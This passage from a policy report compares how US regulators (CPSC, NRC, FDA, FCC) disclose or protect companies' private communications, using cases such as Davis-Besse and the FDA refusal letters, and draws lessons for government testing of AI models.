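Consumer advocates want the agency to be able to publish sooner. Consumer Reports argued that the Peloton delays showed that product safety laws needed an overhaul, and Adler said that no other federal health and safety agency faced the same restriction. Manufacturers want more checks before publication. In August 2026, Product Safety Letter reported that the National Association of Manufacturers had asked the agency to adopt a formal procedure for determining hazards before it issues warnings without a company's agreement.

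A false warning can do lasting damage to a company's sales, and section 6(b) requires the agency to publicize a retraction in a manner equivalent to the original disclosure. The agency therefore has good reason to check the facts with the manufacturer, but less reason to delay a warning over a dispute about wording when both sides know that a child has died. Printing the company's objections beside the warning, as the agency did for Peloton, lets readers see the disagreement without waiting for it to be settled.

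In 2014 and again in 2023, the agency proposed changes to its rules for applying section 6(b) but later withdrew them, according to PRIA's *CPSC Shelves Plans to Tweak Consumer Safety Info Rules*. It has still issued more warnings under the existing restrictions. Brien Lorenze, then its executive director, told the Senate in June 2026 that the monthly average of warnings issued without a company's agreement had risen 159%, according to Mondaq. He was seeking confirmation as a commissioner, so he had an interest in presenting a good record. The figure also doesn't show how long each warning took.

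### Effects on technical discussion

None of these agency documents, trade reports or statements measures whether open meetings made manufacturers' engineers less forthcoming. They do show that technical discussion continues in public. Besides the meeting logs, the agency publishes its staff's letters to standards committees. CPSC's *Current Staff Activities in Voluntary Standards* lists letters on bicycle helmets, bassinets and test methods for baby slings. Companies have a strong reason to keep attending the meetings because the standards affect what they can sell, so their attendance doesn't show whether they leave out embarrassing results from their own laboratories.

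Peloton and the manufacturers' association objected to how the agency issues warnings, and neither objection concerned open meetings. This is only weak evidence that openness is harmless, because companies can discuss their own defects in private and so have little reason to oppose the policy.

Some consumer groups have complained of too little access. The Consumer Federation of America's *Product Safety* describes a letter in which six organizations objected when the agency stopped allowing oral presentations at its annual hearing on priorities. The groups argued that commissioners needed to hear directly from parents and consumer advocates. According to Product Safety Letter, the public could again watch but not speak at the November 2026 meeting on priorities.

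Observers may also not know whose interests a speaker represents. The CPSC had proposed requiring people who sought to make submissions in its proceedings to disclose relevant interests, but it withdrew the proposal in *Disclosure of Interests in Commission Proceedings* (2025). A meeting summary must name the attendees, but the meetings policy does not require it to include who pays them. In an open meeting on AI testing, a researcher funded by a developer could therefore appear in the record as an independent expert.

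## Nuclear power: open regulator meetings beside confidential industry reports

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, also normally lets the public watch its staff meet the companies it regulates. But the industry writes some of its frankest safety reports for its own members and shares them with the NRC on condition that they stay secret. In 1992, in an advocacy group's lawsuit over those reports, a federal appeals court ruled on whether publicity would stop companies from volunteering information. In 2001, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gave the NRC false information despite a legal duty to make it accurate.

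### Open staff meetings

The NRC has had a formal policy on open meetings since 1978. The NRC (2021) issued the current version in March of that year, and the NRC's *Public Meeting FAQ* still named it as the agency's policy in April 2026. It covers planned, formal meetings where staff and outsiders discuss substantive regulatory issues. A brochure from the NRC (2024) puts the number of public meetings at about 800 a year, in three categories:

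| Category | Typical meeting | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Staff discuss a license change with a plant's operator | Watch, and question NRC staff at set points |
| Information | A town hall or open house | Ask questions throughout |
| Comment-gathering | A workshop on a proposed NRC action | Give opinions for the NRC to consider |

Companies mostly meet the staff in observation meetings, where they may answer the public's questions but don't have to.

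The NRC generally announces a meeting at least ten days ahead and posts the agenda, the participants' names and background documents. The agency received two requests for a month's notice in comments on the draft policy, but thought this would interfere with meetings on urgent problems. Staff publish a summary afterward. A 2007 NRC directive required them to do so within 30 working days, but the 2021 policy sets no deadline.

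Like the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the NRC closes meetings about investigations. But it opens some of the meetings that conclude an inspection, including inspections by the special teams it forms to investigate incidents. The public can therefore sometimes hear officials discuss a named company's failure, which the consumer agency would usually discuss in private. Unlike the consumer agency's policy, the NRC's doesn't cover meetings that outsiders host.

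NRC staff can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified, security-related or proprietary information. They can also close a meeting if an audience would interfere with their work or if the meeting might spread "preliminary, pre-decisional, or unverified information". The last reason could cover many of the early test results an AI developer would bring to a meeting. The NRC also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether.

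When the NRC closes a meeting because the material is classified or protected by statute, it may still admit members of the public who hold a security clearance and need to know the information. A similar rule would let a few cleared researchers watch officials and a developer discuss a model's ability to help build weapons.

### Reactor developers before they apply

The policy lists "potential applicants" among the companies that staff may meet in observation meetings, so it can apply before a reactor developer has filed anything. These early meetings are the nuclear industry's nearest equivalent to pre-deployment engagement. If a startup wanted to ask which tests the NRC would expect for a new cooling system, staff would normally announce the meeting, let the public listen to the discussion of the tests, and close the part that covered the startup's proprietary design.

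Competitors would learn from the announcement that the startup was preparing an application, much as an AI developer's competitors could learn about a coming launch from a log entry. The startup probably has less to lose, because licensing and building a reactor takes years, while a rival AI company could bring forward its release within weeks.

Staff can also hold an early conversation in private if it is a general exchange of information with no direct, substantive connection to a specific regulatory decision. If the discussion moves toward such a decision, they may tell the company to save the subject for a public meeting. This works for an agency that issues licenses, but CAISI issues none, so it could describe nearly all its meetings as general exchanges. If the Commerce Department copied the NRC's wording, it might open very few CAISI meetings to the public.

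### The industry's confidential reports

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose members include every American nuclear operator. INPO has no legal power over its members and relies on peer pressure.

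GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes two kinds of confidential INPO report. INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months and wrote a report on it. NRC inspectors stationed at the plant had to read this report, but the NRC told them not to take it away, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. INPO also wrote reports on equipment failures and mistakes that might happen again at other plants. Its analysts asked plant employees for candid comments, and INPO sent the reports to all its members. Since 1982 it had also sent them to the NRC, which agreed not to release them without INPO's consent.

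INPO officials told GAO that wider distribution would make companies and their employees less open. They also predicted that a company facing public criticism would aim to meet the legal requirements instead of exceeding them. This is plausible for the plant evaluations, which used a higher standard than the law, so a plant could obey every rule and still look bad in the newspapers. But GAO did not test the claim. When GAO asked NRC staff the same question, they pointed to INPO's answer and a court ruling.

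Much of the factual information about an event was already public, because operators had to report shutdowns and other significant events directly to the NRC and anyone could read those reports. INPO's confidentiality therefore mainly protected its analysis and what employees had told it. The NRC and INPO also agreed to put the minutes of their coordination meetings in the NRC's public document room.

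Even so, the public lost some information. The NRC normally published a notice when it learned of a problem that might affect several plants, about 90 times a year. Over two years it dropped about 12 other notices, roughly one for every 15 it published, because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent its members a report on the same problem. That warning went to plant operators but not to people living near the plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject.

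INPO's evaluations also replaced some NRC inspections for a time. In 1981 the NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management. In 1982 it began cutting them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive. That may have been a sensible use of inspectors, but it meant the NRC was checking less for itself. By 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections.

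### The Critical Mass lawsuit

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, filed a FOIA request for the event reports that INPO had given the NRC. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, and the group sued.

For most of the next eight years, the judges applied a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks*, which treated business information as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had trouble showing that it would lose information, because it conceded that it had "ample statutory authority" to make plant operators hand over the reports. INPO also hadn't threatened to stop writing the reports or sending them to its members. According to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*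 (1991), a D.C. Circuit ruling partway through the case, INPO said only that it would stop volunteering them to the NRC.

The remaining question was whether disclosure would make the reports worse. In 1991 a panel of three appeals judges sent the case back for testimony from working-level employees about how much confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts. These were the people who might become less candid, so their testimony could have been unusually good evidence on the chilling effect, even if some felt pressure to support their employers. But the full court set the panel's ruling aside and decided the case without that testimony.

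In its final decision, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies have to supply but created an easier one for information they volunteer. Volunteered business information would be confidential if the supplier would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. The agency had to prove that custom but no longer had to prove harm.

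Judge Buckley's majority opinion called it "a matter of common sense" that disclosing information volunteered in confidence would jeopardize the government's ability to keep getting it. INPO's threat to stop sending the reports supports this. But it doesn't show that employees would have told INPO less, and INPO planned to keep sharing its reports among its members regardless.

Plant operators also had a good reason to be frank with each other, because the type of valve that failed at one plant might be installed at another. AI developers might share less with a similar body, even under the same promise of secrecy, because they compete for many of the same customers.

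The Critical Mass group warned that agencies and companies could keep information secret by agreeing to leave its submission voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The court's majority replied that FOIA doesn't require an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals court judge, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could now make a type of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. She also argued that INPO's reports would help the public assess how well the NRC responded to known hazards, which is the kind of oversight FOIA is meant to support.

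Ginsburg cited a 1990 case about silicone breast implants. A company had voluntarily given the Food and Drug Administration animal test results and surveys of consumer complaints that reflected badly on its product. A trial judge ruled that Exemption 4 did not protect these records, partly because the agency could have compelled the company to provide the same information. Ginsburg pointed out that companies don't customarily publish this kind of information, so the majority's test would encourage them to fight its release.

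The same could be said of a test in which an AI model's safeguard failed. But CAISI can't simply order a developer to hand over its results, as the NRC could with a plant operator. If developers stopped volunteering their results, CAISI might not get them at all. The majority's argument is therefore stronger for AI testing than it was for nuclear plants.

### What protects volunteered information now

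The Supreme Court replaced both tests in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. The trial judge thought the predictions of competitive harm were speculative and ordered the department to release the figures, but a grocery trade group appealed. The Court ruled 6–3 for the trade group, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret, so the government no longer has to show substantial competitive harm.

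Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in part, and Ginsburg, by then a justice, joined him. According to Fenster's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*, they argued that dropping the harm requirement went against FOIA's general purpose of broad disclosure.

Under the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, agencies should now consider whether the company customarily keeps the information private and whether the government gave some assurance of confidentiality. The assurance can be implied, for example by an agency's long history of protecting similar records. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether an assurance is necessary. According to *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a page on a trade-law blog, multiple courts have since ruled that it isn't.

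The test under Exemption 4 is now the same whether a company volunteers information or has to supply it. Leaving a report voluntary therefore no longer makes it easier for an agency to withhold, which removes much of the incentive to keep reports voluntary that the Critical Mass group had warned about. FOIA still separately requires an agency to foresee harm from disclosure before it withholds a report.

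A developer that keeps a bad test result private and gives it to CAISI under a written promise of confidentiality has a strong claim to protection. The judges in *Critical Mass* treated INPO's safety reports as commercial information, so a result about safety could probably qualify too. But under the Justice Department guidance, information loses its confidential character if the agency has warned the company that it will publish that information. CAISI could therefore announce that it will publish meeting dates and short summaries while promising to protect the underlying test results.

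The emphasis on custom could also disadvantage open companies. If a developer routinely publishes its results on a particular test and then gets a bad one, it may find it harder than a more secretive competitor would to argue that it customarily keeps such results private.

### False statements about Davis-Besse

The law required the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which operated the Davis-Besse plant, to give the NRC accurate answers. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC between September and November 2001.

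The reactor's control rods passed through 69 nozzles in its steel lid, called the reactor head. The cooling water contained boric acid, so a leaking nozzle could leave acid deposits and corrode the steel. In 2001 several other plants found cracks running around their nozzles. Such a crack could eventually break a nozzle off, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

That August the NRC required operators of similar reactors to report how they had checked for cracks. Any operator that didn't plan to inspect its reactor head by December 31 had to justify waiting. NRC rules required the answers to be complete and accurate.

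Davis-Besse was due to shut down for refueling in late March 2002. Its staff estimated that starting in January would keep the plant closed for 45 days instead of 34 and cost more, mainly because the company would have to buy replacement electricity. The company sent the NRC five letters arguing that the plant could safely run until March. Four contained false statements:

| Letter | What the company wrote | What its employees knew |
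|---|---|---|
| 2731 | Inspections followed the plant's procedure for controlling acid corrosion | An engineer had noted in 1996 that staff could not fully carry out the procedure |
| 2735 | Staff inspected the entire reactor head in 1996 | A videotape showed that the inspection ports did not allow this |
| 2741 | Staff cleaned the head in 2000 to allow a good inspection in 2002 | The engineer who inspected it in 2000 knew that substantial acid deposits remained |
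| 2745 | The whole head was visible in 1996, and staff inspected all but four nozzles | The 1996 videotape showed otherwise |

The engineer who did the incomplete 1996 inspection reviewed and approved the first two letters. The last letter included an estimate of the risk of reactor core damage, which relied partly on the claim about 1996. When the author of the estimate checked that claim, the same engineer assured him it was correct.

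The NRC let the plant run until February 15, 2002. In March, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor head, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle had corroded the steel. Prosecutors also alleged that two of the people charged had given the NRC photographs with captions that falsely suggested good conditions for inspection.

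The company made the false statements it admitted to in formal answers to compulsory questions, which several employees had reviewed, not in hasty remarks before an audience. It didn't mention fear of publicity in its admissions, and the cost of an early shutdown gave it an obvious reason to mislead the NRC. As with Peloton, confidentiality wouldn't have removed that reason, because the NRC could have pressed for an early inspection whether it learned about the acid publicly or privately.

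An engineer might still have found it easier to mention the deposits to INPO's analysts than to the NRC. The agreement doesn't cover what anyone at the plant told INPO, so it doesn't show whether the confidential channel worked better.

### The penalties and the chance of being caught

The company agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.35 million for community projects. It had already paid the NRC a $5.45 million civil penalty, which the NRC (2006) described as the largest in its history. The company could not legally pass either cost on to its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The plant also stayed closed for two years.

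A jury later convicted David Geisen, a former manager, of concealing information from the NRC and making false statements to it. The Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) reports that he received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and 200 hours of community service.

The Justice Department said the $28 million reflected the revenue the company gained by misleading the NRC and delaying inspections. A fine of that size takes away the profit from a lie the government discovers, but it is too small to deter a company that expects to get away with lying. If the gain was $28 million and the two penalties totaled $33.45 million, lying would still have been profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 84%. The long closure and the prosecution of individuals probably did more to deter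 other operators.

The best way to raise that chance is to check what companies say. In 1984, NRC inspectors examined how the Davis-Besse plant was managed but did not detect the potential for extensive failures in the system that supplied water for cooling. After the system failed, GAO reports, the NRC replaced those inspections with ones that also examined the equipment. In 2001, the company had a videotape showing that its account of the 1996 inspection was false. An AI tester who accepts a developer's account of a safeguard test without seeing the test records could be misled in the same way.

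## Medicines: private meetings before approval, publication afterwards

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas the Davis-Besse plant already had its license, so its operator could keep selling electricity while it misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Before approval, the drug company's scientists meet FDA reviewers in private, sometimes over several years, to discuss trials that may be going badly. The FDA publishes much of its reasoning once it approves a drug, and in 2025 it also began publishing letters about drugs it had refused.

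### Six types of meeting

FDA guidance (2026) describes six types of formal meeting with sponsors, the companies that develop drugs. The agency negotiated the deadlines for these meetings under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, through which companies help pay for its reviews.

| Type | Typical purpose | Meeting held within | Briefing package due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restart a stalled program, address an important safety issue, or discuss a recent refusal | 30 days of the request | With the request |
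| B | Prepare to start human trials or to apply for approval | 60 days | 30 days before the meeting |
| B (end of phase) | Review early trials, usually before the large phase 3 trials | 70 days | 50 days before |
| C | Other questions about development and review | 75 days | Usually 47 days before |
| D | Settle one or two narrow issues | 50 days | With the request |
| INTERACT | Get early advice on an unusually novel product | 75 days | With the request |

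A company requests a meeting in writing, listing its questions (generally no more than ten) and the people it plans to bring. It then summarizes the data behind each question in a briefing package. There it should state whether it changed a trial's endpoints (the outcomes the trial measures) while the trial was running and, before phase 3, describe major safety concerns. According to the guidance, merely calling a result significant doesn't give reviewers enough information to spot problems the company may have missed.

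Companies therefore have to give the agency much of the candid information it needs in writing, before the meeting. Reviewers send preliminary answers two or five days ahead, and a company that is satisfied with them can ask to cancel. According to the guidance, a meeting may still be worthwhile because reviewers can ask about other matters, such as particular safety concerns.

The FDA forbids recordings of the meetings. Within 30 days, it sends the company official minutes that list agreements, disagreements and next steps. The company can object to the minutes, and if the agency amends them, it also records any objections that remain.

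A company about to spend years on a trial needs the minutes as proof that the FDA accepted its design, and the agency's reviewers need them as proof of what they advised. The FDA therefore writes its minutes for people who will rely on them, whereas the European Commission's managers published as few as 25 words about a meeting.

### What the FDA keeps secret

The FDA has traditionally refused to confirm that a pending application exists. Arnold & Porter's *Implications of FDA’s Radical Transparency Plan* (2025) explains that the agency has always believed the law bars it from revealing even that a company is testing a particular drug, with very narrow exceptions. Under that rule, the FDA could not publish an ordinary contact log, because an entry would reveal the drug. Companies may announce their own applications, and many do.

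If the FDA refers a drug to an advisory committee of outside experts, the public may learn about the review before the agency decides, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act ordinarily requires the committee to meet in public. After approval, the FDA posts its review documents, including any earlier letters refusing the same drug, in a database called Drugs@FDA.

If the FDA never approved a drug, the refusal letter usually stayed secret, so the public learned least about the drugs with the most serious problems. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, must publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

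### What companies left out

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published a study in the medical journal BMJ that used the agency's access to these secret letters. They took 61 refusal letters for new drugs, divided them into separate statements, and checked whether each company's press release contained a matching statement. RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives the main results:

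| What the FDA wrote | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher mortality in treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The FDA has used the study to argue for publication, telling the public that sponsors "avoided mentioning 85 percent" of its concerns about safety and efficacy (quoted in McDermott's *How CRL publication could reshape sponsor disclosures*). The number is right, but it makes the companies look slightly worse than they were. A press release is much shorter than a refusal letter, so even a company trying to be fair would leave out some minor points, and leaving out a concern is not the same as making a false statement. The six companies that left out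 higher mortality are much harder to excuse.

Open advisory meetings seem to have made little difference to what companies announced. According to Pink Sheet (2015), 35 of the 61 applications went to a committee. Companies disclosed at least one of the FDA's concerns in 63% of those cases and 58% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In 18 cases the committee favored approval but the FDA then refused it, so someone who watched only the public meeting could have badly misjudged the drug.

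Companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, in which the FDA declines to begin a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed 16 of 103 letters and 35 of the 644 reasons the agency gave.

The reviewers who noticed the extra deaths presumably found them in data the companies submitted. If so, the companies told the regulator about a serious problem and then kept it from everyone else. This is a strong argument for the regulator to publish its own findings, since asking companies to tell officials more would not have helped the public. Herder (2018), in *Reviving the FDA’s Authority*, notes that the press releases were often the only public information about a letter's contents.

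The results also give some support to the case for private meetings, because companies that said so little in public still gave data to the FDA. But they had to supply data to win approval, so the study doesn't show that privacy made them more candid.

### Publication since 2025

The FDA's first bulk release, in July 2025, added very little to the public record. It contained more than 200 letters, all about drugs the agency later approved. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) points out that the vast majority were already on Drugs@FDA.

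The FDA took a new step on September 4 by posting 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to release future letters promptly. It said it would remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information but leave in the companies' names. It expected publication to help companies avoid common mistakes and to ensure that companies gave investors the full context of a refusal.

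The policy has been unstable since then. On April 20, 2026, an unnamed drugmaker petitioned the FDA to stop releasing rejection letters, calling the releases unlawful. BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters* reports that the company wanted at least advance notice, ten days to object, and a written explanation if the agency published anyway. The FDA paused the releases that month, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. It posted 14 more letters on July 10. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases appeared to have paused again.

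The legal problem is that the FDA's own regulations treat the existence of an application as confidential. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that publishing some of the letters is "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). The agency has asked Congress for explicit authority and planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) gave October as the expected date for the proposal.

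Jungman also recalled that the FDA had once considered letting companies review the redactions before publication, but decided it didn't have the staff. The later policy, she said, avoided the staffing problem by leaving out company review. The petitioner complained that, as a result, a letter to Immedica Pharma gave competitors "a roadmap" to approval. A missed redaction in a report on an AI safeguard could help an attacker, so an agency that tests AI models would have more reason than the FDA to let the developer check a report before publication.

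### Companies' reactions

Drugmakers have long disagreed about whether the FDA should publish its refusal letters. When the agency proposed this in 2010, Bausch+Lomb warned that the letters could expose confidential trial designs, but GSK supported the idea if the agency protected information that would really help competitors. More recently, Disc Medicine published its own refusal letter alongside its announcement, and its chief executive, John Quisel, said the company was proud to be part of the new standard. Capricor Therapeutics complained that it had received no notice and accused the agency of misinterpreting its data.

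Companies' announcements to investors seem to have become more detailed. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, said so in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, though she had not seen a formal study. Companies have a good legal reason to be careful, because shareholders who sue may cite any discrepancy between the FDA's letter and the company's account of it, as Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns.

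### Signs of caution in meetings

There is much less evidence about what companies tell the FDA. The most direct account comes from Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, who described a "retrenchment" in companies' meetings with the agency and worry about the minutes at an industry conference in June 2026, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Her firm had already warned in *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law And Tradition* (2025) that companies must assume a letter could make public what they tell the FDA.

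Temkin wants the FDA to stop posting letters until it finishes its rule, and she gives no numbers to support her impression. But as a lawyer who advises drug companies, she is well placed to notice if they become more guarded, and they have some reason to be. BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* describes a dispute over a melanoma drug made by Replimune. After the FDA first refused to approve the drug in 2025, Replimune's chief executive said that the company and the agency had agreed on the design of a confirmatory study. In its second letter, which became public, the FDA replied that its advice had "remained consistent" in communications since March 2021.

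The letter made public the agency's account of part of a private exchange. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the minutes, which remain private. Baral said companies are "completely loath" to release minutes because they consider their questions and the FDA's feedback proprietary. A company in Replimune's position might now avoid asking an open-ended question if it feared the answer would reappear in a refusal letter.

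Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expects companies to change how they write their applications and the FDA to change how it writes its letters, and thinks that within two years people will have forgotten why publication seemed important. He may well be right that everyone will adjust. But if reviewers adjust by leaving out doubts, the company receiving the letter will learn less about how to fix its drug.

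Like CAISI, the FDA could investigate how publication affects candor by comparing how many problems companies raised unprompted in briefing packages and minutes before and after September 2025. The pauses in 2026 are less useful for comparison because companies knew publication might resume.

### How approval power changes the incentive

Peloton could keep selling its treadmill before it reported the injuries, but a drug company has to persuade the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before it can sell it, so it earns nothing from the drug by staying silent. Advice that improves the chances of approval can matter far more to the company than the embarrassment of asking for it.

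Suppose discussing an awkward trial result would raise a drug's chance of approval from 50% to 60%, and approval is worth $500 million. The discussion is worth $50 million on average, so the company would discuss the result even if it expected publication to cost $40 million. The AI developer in the earlier invented example faced the same loss from publication but kept quiet, because the government could offer technical help worth only $5 million.

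A drug company may still have reason to hide a bad result from the FDA if it believes that the result would lead to rejection and that reviewers will never find it. But the FDA can refuse approval until it gets the data it wants, while a developer in the voluntary American review of AI models can leave and, at least formally, release its model anyway. Drug companies might therefore tolerate publicity that would drive AI developers out of a voluntary program.

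CAISI could still keep official minutes of its meetings, as the FDA does, because doing so doesn't require the power to approve products. A developer might tell its customers that government testers had found nothing wrong with a safeguard. If the minutes recorded a failed test, CAISI could correct that claim and keep the rest of the discussion private.

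## Logs of outside contacts at the FCC, the White House regulatory office and financial regulators

The FDA writes minutes of its private meetings with drug companies but doesn't publish them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone and internet services, requires a company that privately discusses a proposed rule with officials to write a public account of the meeting. The White House office that reviews federal regulations and the agencies that oversee banks have also logged private meetings, usually in less detail. Companies kept asking for meetings under all three disclosure systems, but mostly to argue for rules they wanted. The logs are therefore much better evidence of who gets access to officials than of whether companies admit their own problems.

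### The FCC's rule for private meetings

An ex parte contact is a communication with decision-makers about a pending matter, made outside the public record or without the other parties present. The FCC bans these contacts in some proceedings and leaves them unrestricted in others. In ordinary rulemaking, it allows them if they are disclosed, under a category called "permit-but-disclose".

In a permit-but-disclose proceeding, a company that meets officials must file a memo listing everyone who took part and summarizing the data and arguments it presented. The summary must do more than list subjects, and the rule in eCFR generally requires more than one or two sentences. If the company only repeated points from its earlier filings, it can cite the relevant pages or paragraphs instead. It must also file any documents it showed to officials.

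The memo is normally due within two business days, according to the FCC's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* About a week before commissioners meet to vote, the FCC publishes the agenda, and from the next day outsiders can't lobby on those items unless officials ask for or approve the contact. A company that meets officials during that week must file its memo by midnight the same day, and its opponents have until the end of the next business day to reply.

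A company can keep confidential material out of the public version of a memo by filing the full memo on paper and a redacted copy online at the same time. Readers can still see that the meeting happened and that the company withheld something.

At the FCC, the company writes the memo, whereas an agency employee writes it at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The FCC considered switching to staff summaries in 2011 but decided they would take too much staff time and lead to arguments with companies over accuracy. Instead, the company must send its memo to the officials who attended the meeting so they can ask for corrections, and the FCC can fine companies that break the rules. An awkward exchange could still go unrecorded if the company left it out and nobody objected.

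### Two court rulings on private contacts

The FCC adopted its disclosure rules after losing a court case. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the commission's rules on pay cable television and criticized officials for talking privately with outsiders throughout the rulemaking without documenting the conversations. The list of contacts that the court ordered the FCC to produce ran to 60 pages. The judges would not accept "one administrative record for the public and this court and another for the Commission" and well-connected insiders. They did not object to informal contacts, which they called the "bread and butter" of administration, but they wanted summaries in the public file so that other interested parties could respond.

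Four years later, in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the same court reviewed Environmental Protection Agency limits on pollution from new coal-fired power plants. Agency officials had met coal companies, a senator and the White House after the public comment period closed. The court ruled that the Clean Air Act allowed such meetings and did not require the agency to document all of them, although it might have to summarize a conversation of central importance to the rule. The agency could leave a policy meeting with the President out of the file.

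Both cases were about rulemaking, in which several sides compete to influence a decision and each needs to know what the others have said. A government review of one unreleased AI model usually involves only one company. The FCC's rules exempt proceedings with only one party, so that party and the commission can talk freely without filing anything. The public has an interest in a model review but isn't a party to it, so an agency that copied the FCC's rules word for word might get no disclosure from its meetings with a single developer.

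Another FCC rule would work badly for AI testing. When another federal agency gives the FCC facts about a matter they both oversee, the FCC can't rely on those facts in its decision unless it can disclose them. This is fair to people who want to challenge a telecommunications rule, but an official who learns privately that a model's filter against weapons questions fails needs to be able to act before anyone can safely publish the details.

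### Why the FCC demanded fuller summaries

Before 2011, a company that met with FCC officials had to file a notice only if it presented new data or arguments, and the company decided whether it had. The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission’s Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) explains that some meetings therefore left no record, and that many of the notices companies filed contained little about what they had discussed.

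The order cites a 2007 GAO review of hundreds of notices from four rulemakings. Most appeared to comply, but one did not identify the organization or the subject, another discussed a research report without attaching it, and others only referred readers to the company's written comments. Opponents of the reform pointed out that few people complained about violations, but the FCC reasonably replied that outsiders could hardly complain about a meeting they didn't know had taken place.

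Companies may have written vague notices to hide something, or only because the rule allowed it and a short notice was less work. The telephone company Qwest argued that companies already had a reason to write complete notices, since the FCC could base a decision on what was in them. That reason applies to a company's best arguments, but much less to a bad test result, which the company would rather nobody relied on.

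According to the FCC, companies that opposed fuller meeting summaries complained mainly of repetition, expense and delay. The concern that people would say less came up when consumer groups and others proposed a more intrusive measure, audio recordings of the meetings. The National Association of Broadcasters warned that compulsory recordings would "unduly inhibit the free flow of information". The FCC rejected recordings as impractical. The objections were untested lobbying positions, but they fit the evidence from the Federal Reserve, where full transcripts seem to have inhibited members more than short summaries did.

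The order doesn't compare the number of meetings before and after the disclosure rules, so it can't show whether contact fell. Media Access Project, an advocacy group, told the FCC that private contacts in the last week before a vote had become increasingly common, which suggests that disclosure did little to deter them. There is less evidence on whether companies moved to other channels. Marcus Spectrum's *Maybe This ex parte Kerfuffle Will Lead to Real Reform*, a blog post by a critic of the FCC's enforcement, repeats a 2016 claim that a Senate report had found emails showing an attempt to avoid ex parte filings. The blogger said he had no idea whether the allegations were correct.

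### The White House log

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews other agencies' important regulations before publication. In the 1980s critics complained that business groups were using private meetings there to influence rules. President Clinton responded in 1993 with an executive order requiring the office to log its meetings with outsiders about rules under review and to make their written submissions public.

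Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, used the log to study whether lobbying changed the rules. Of the 1,526 final rules the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, outsiders had lobbied on only 126 (8.3%). For those rules, they compared the draft the agency sent to the White House with the published version, using software that ignores minor changes in punctuation and formatting. The median rule changed by 11%, and the most heavily edited rule changed by 86%.

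Each extra group that lobbied on a rule was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change in its text, so 20 groups would be associated with about 12 points. Each extra meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more change.

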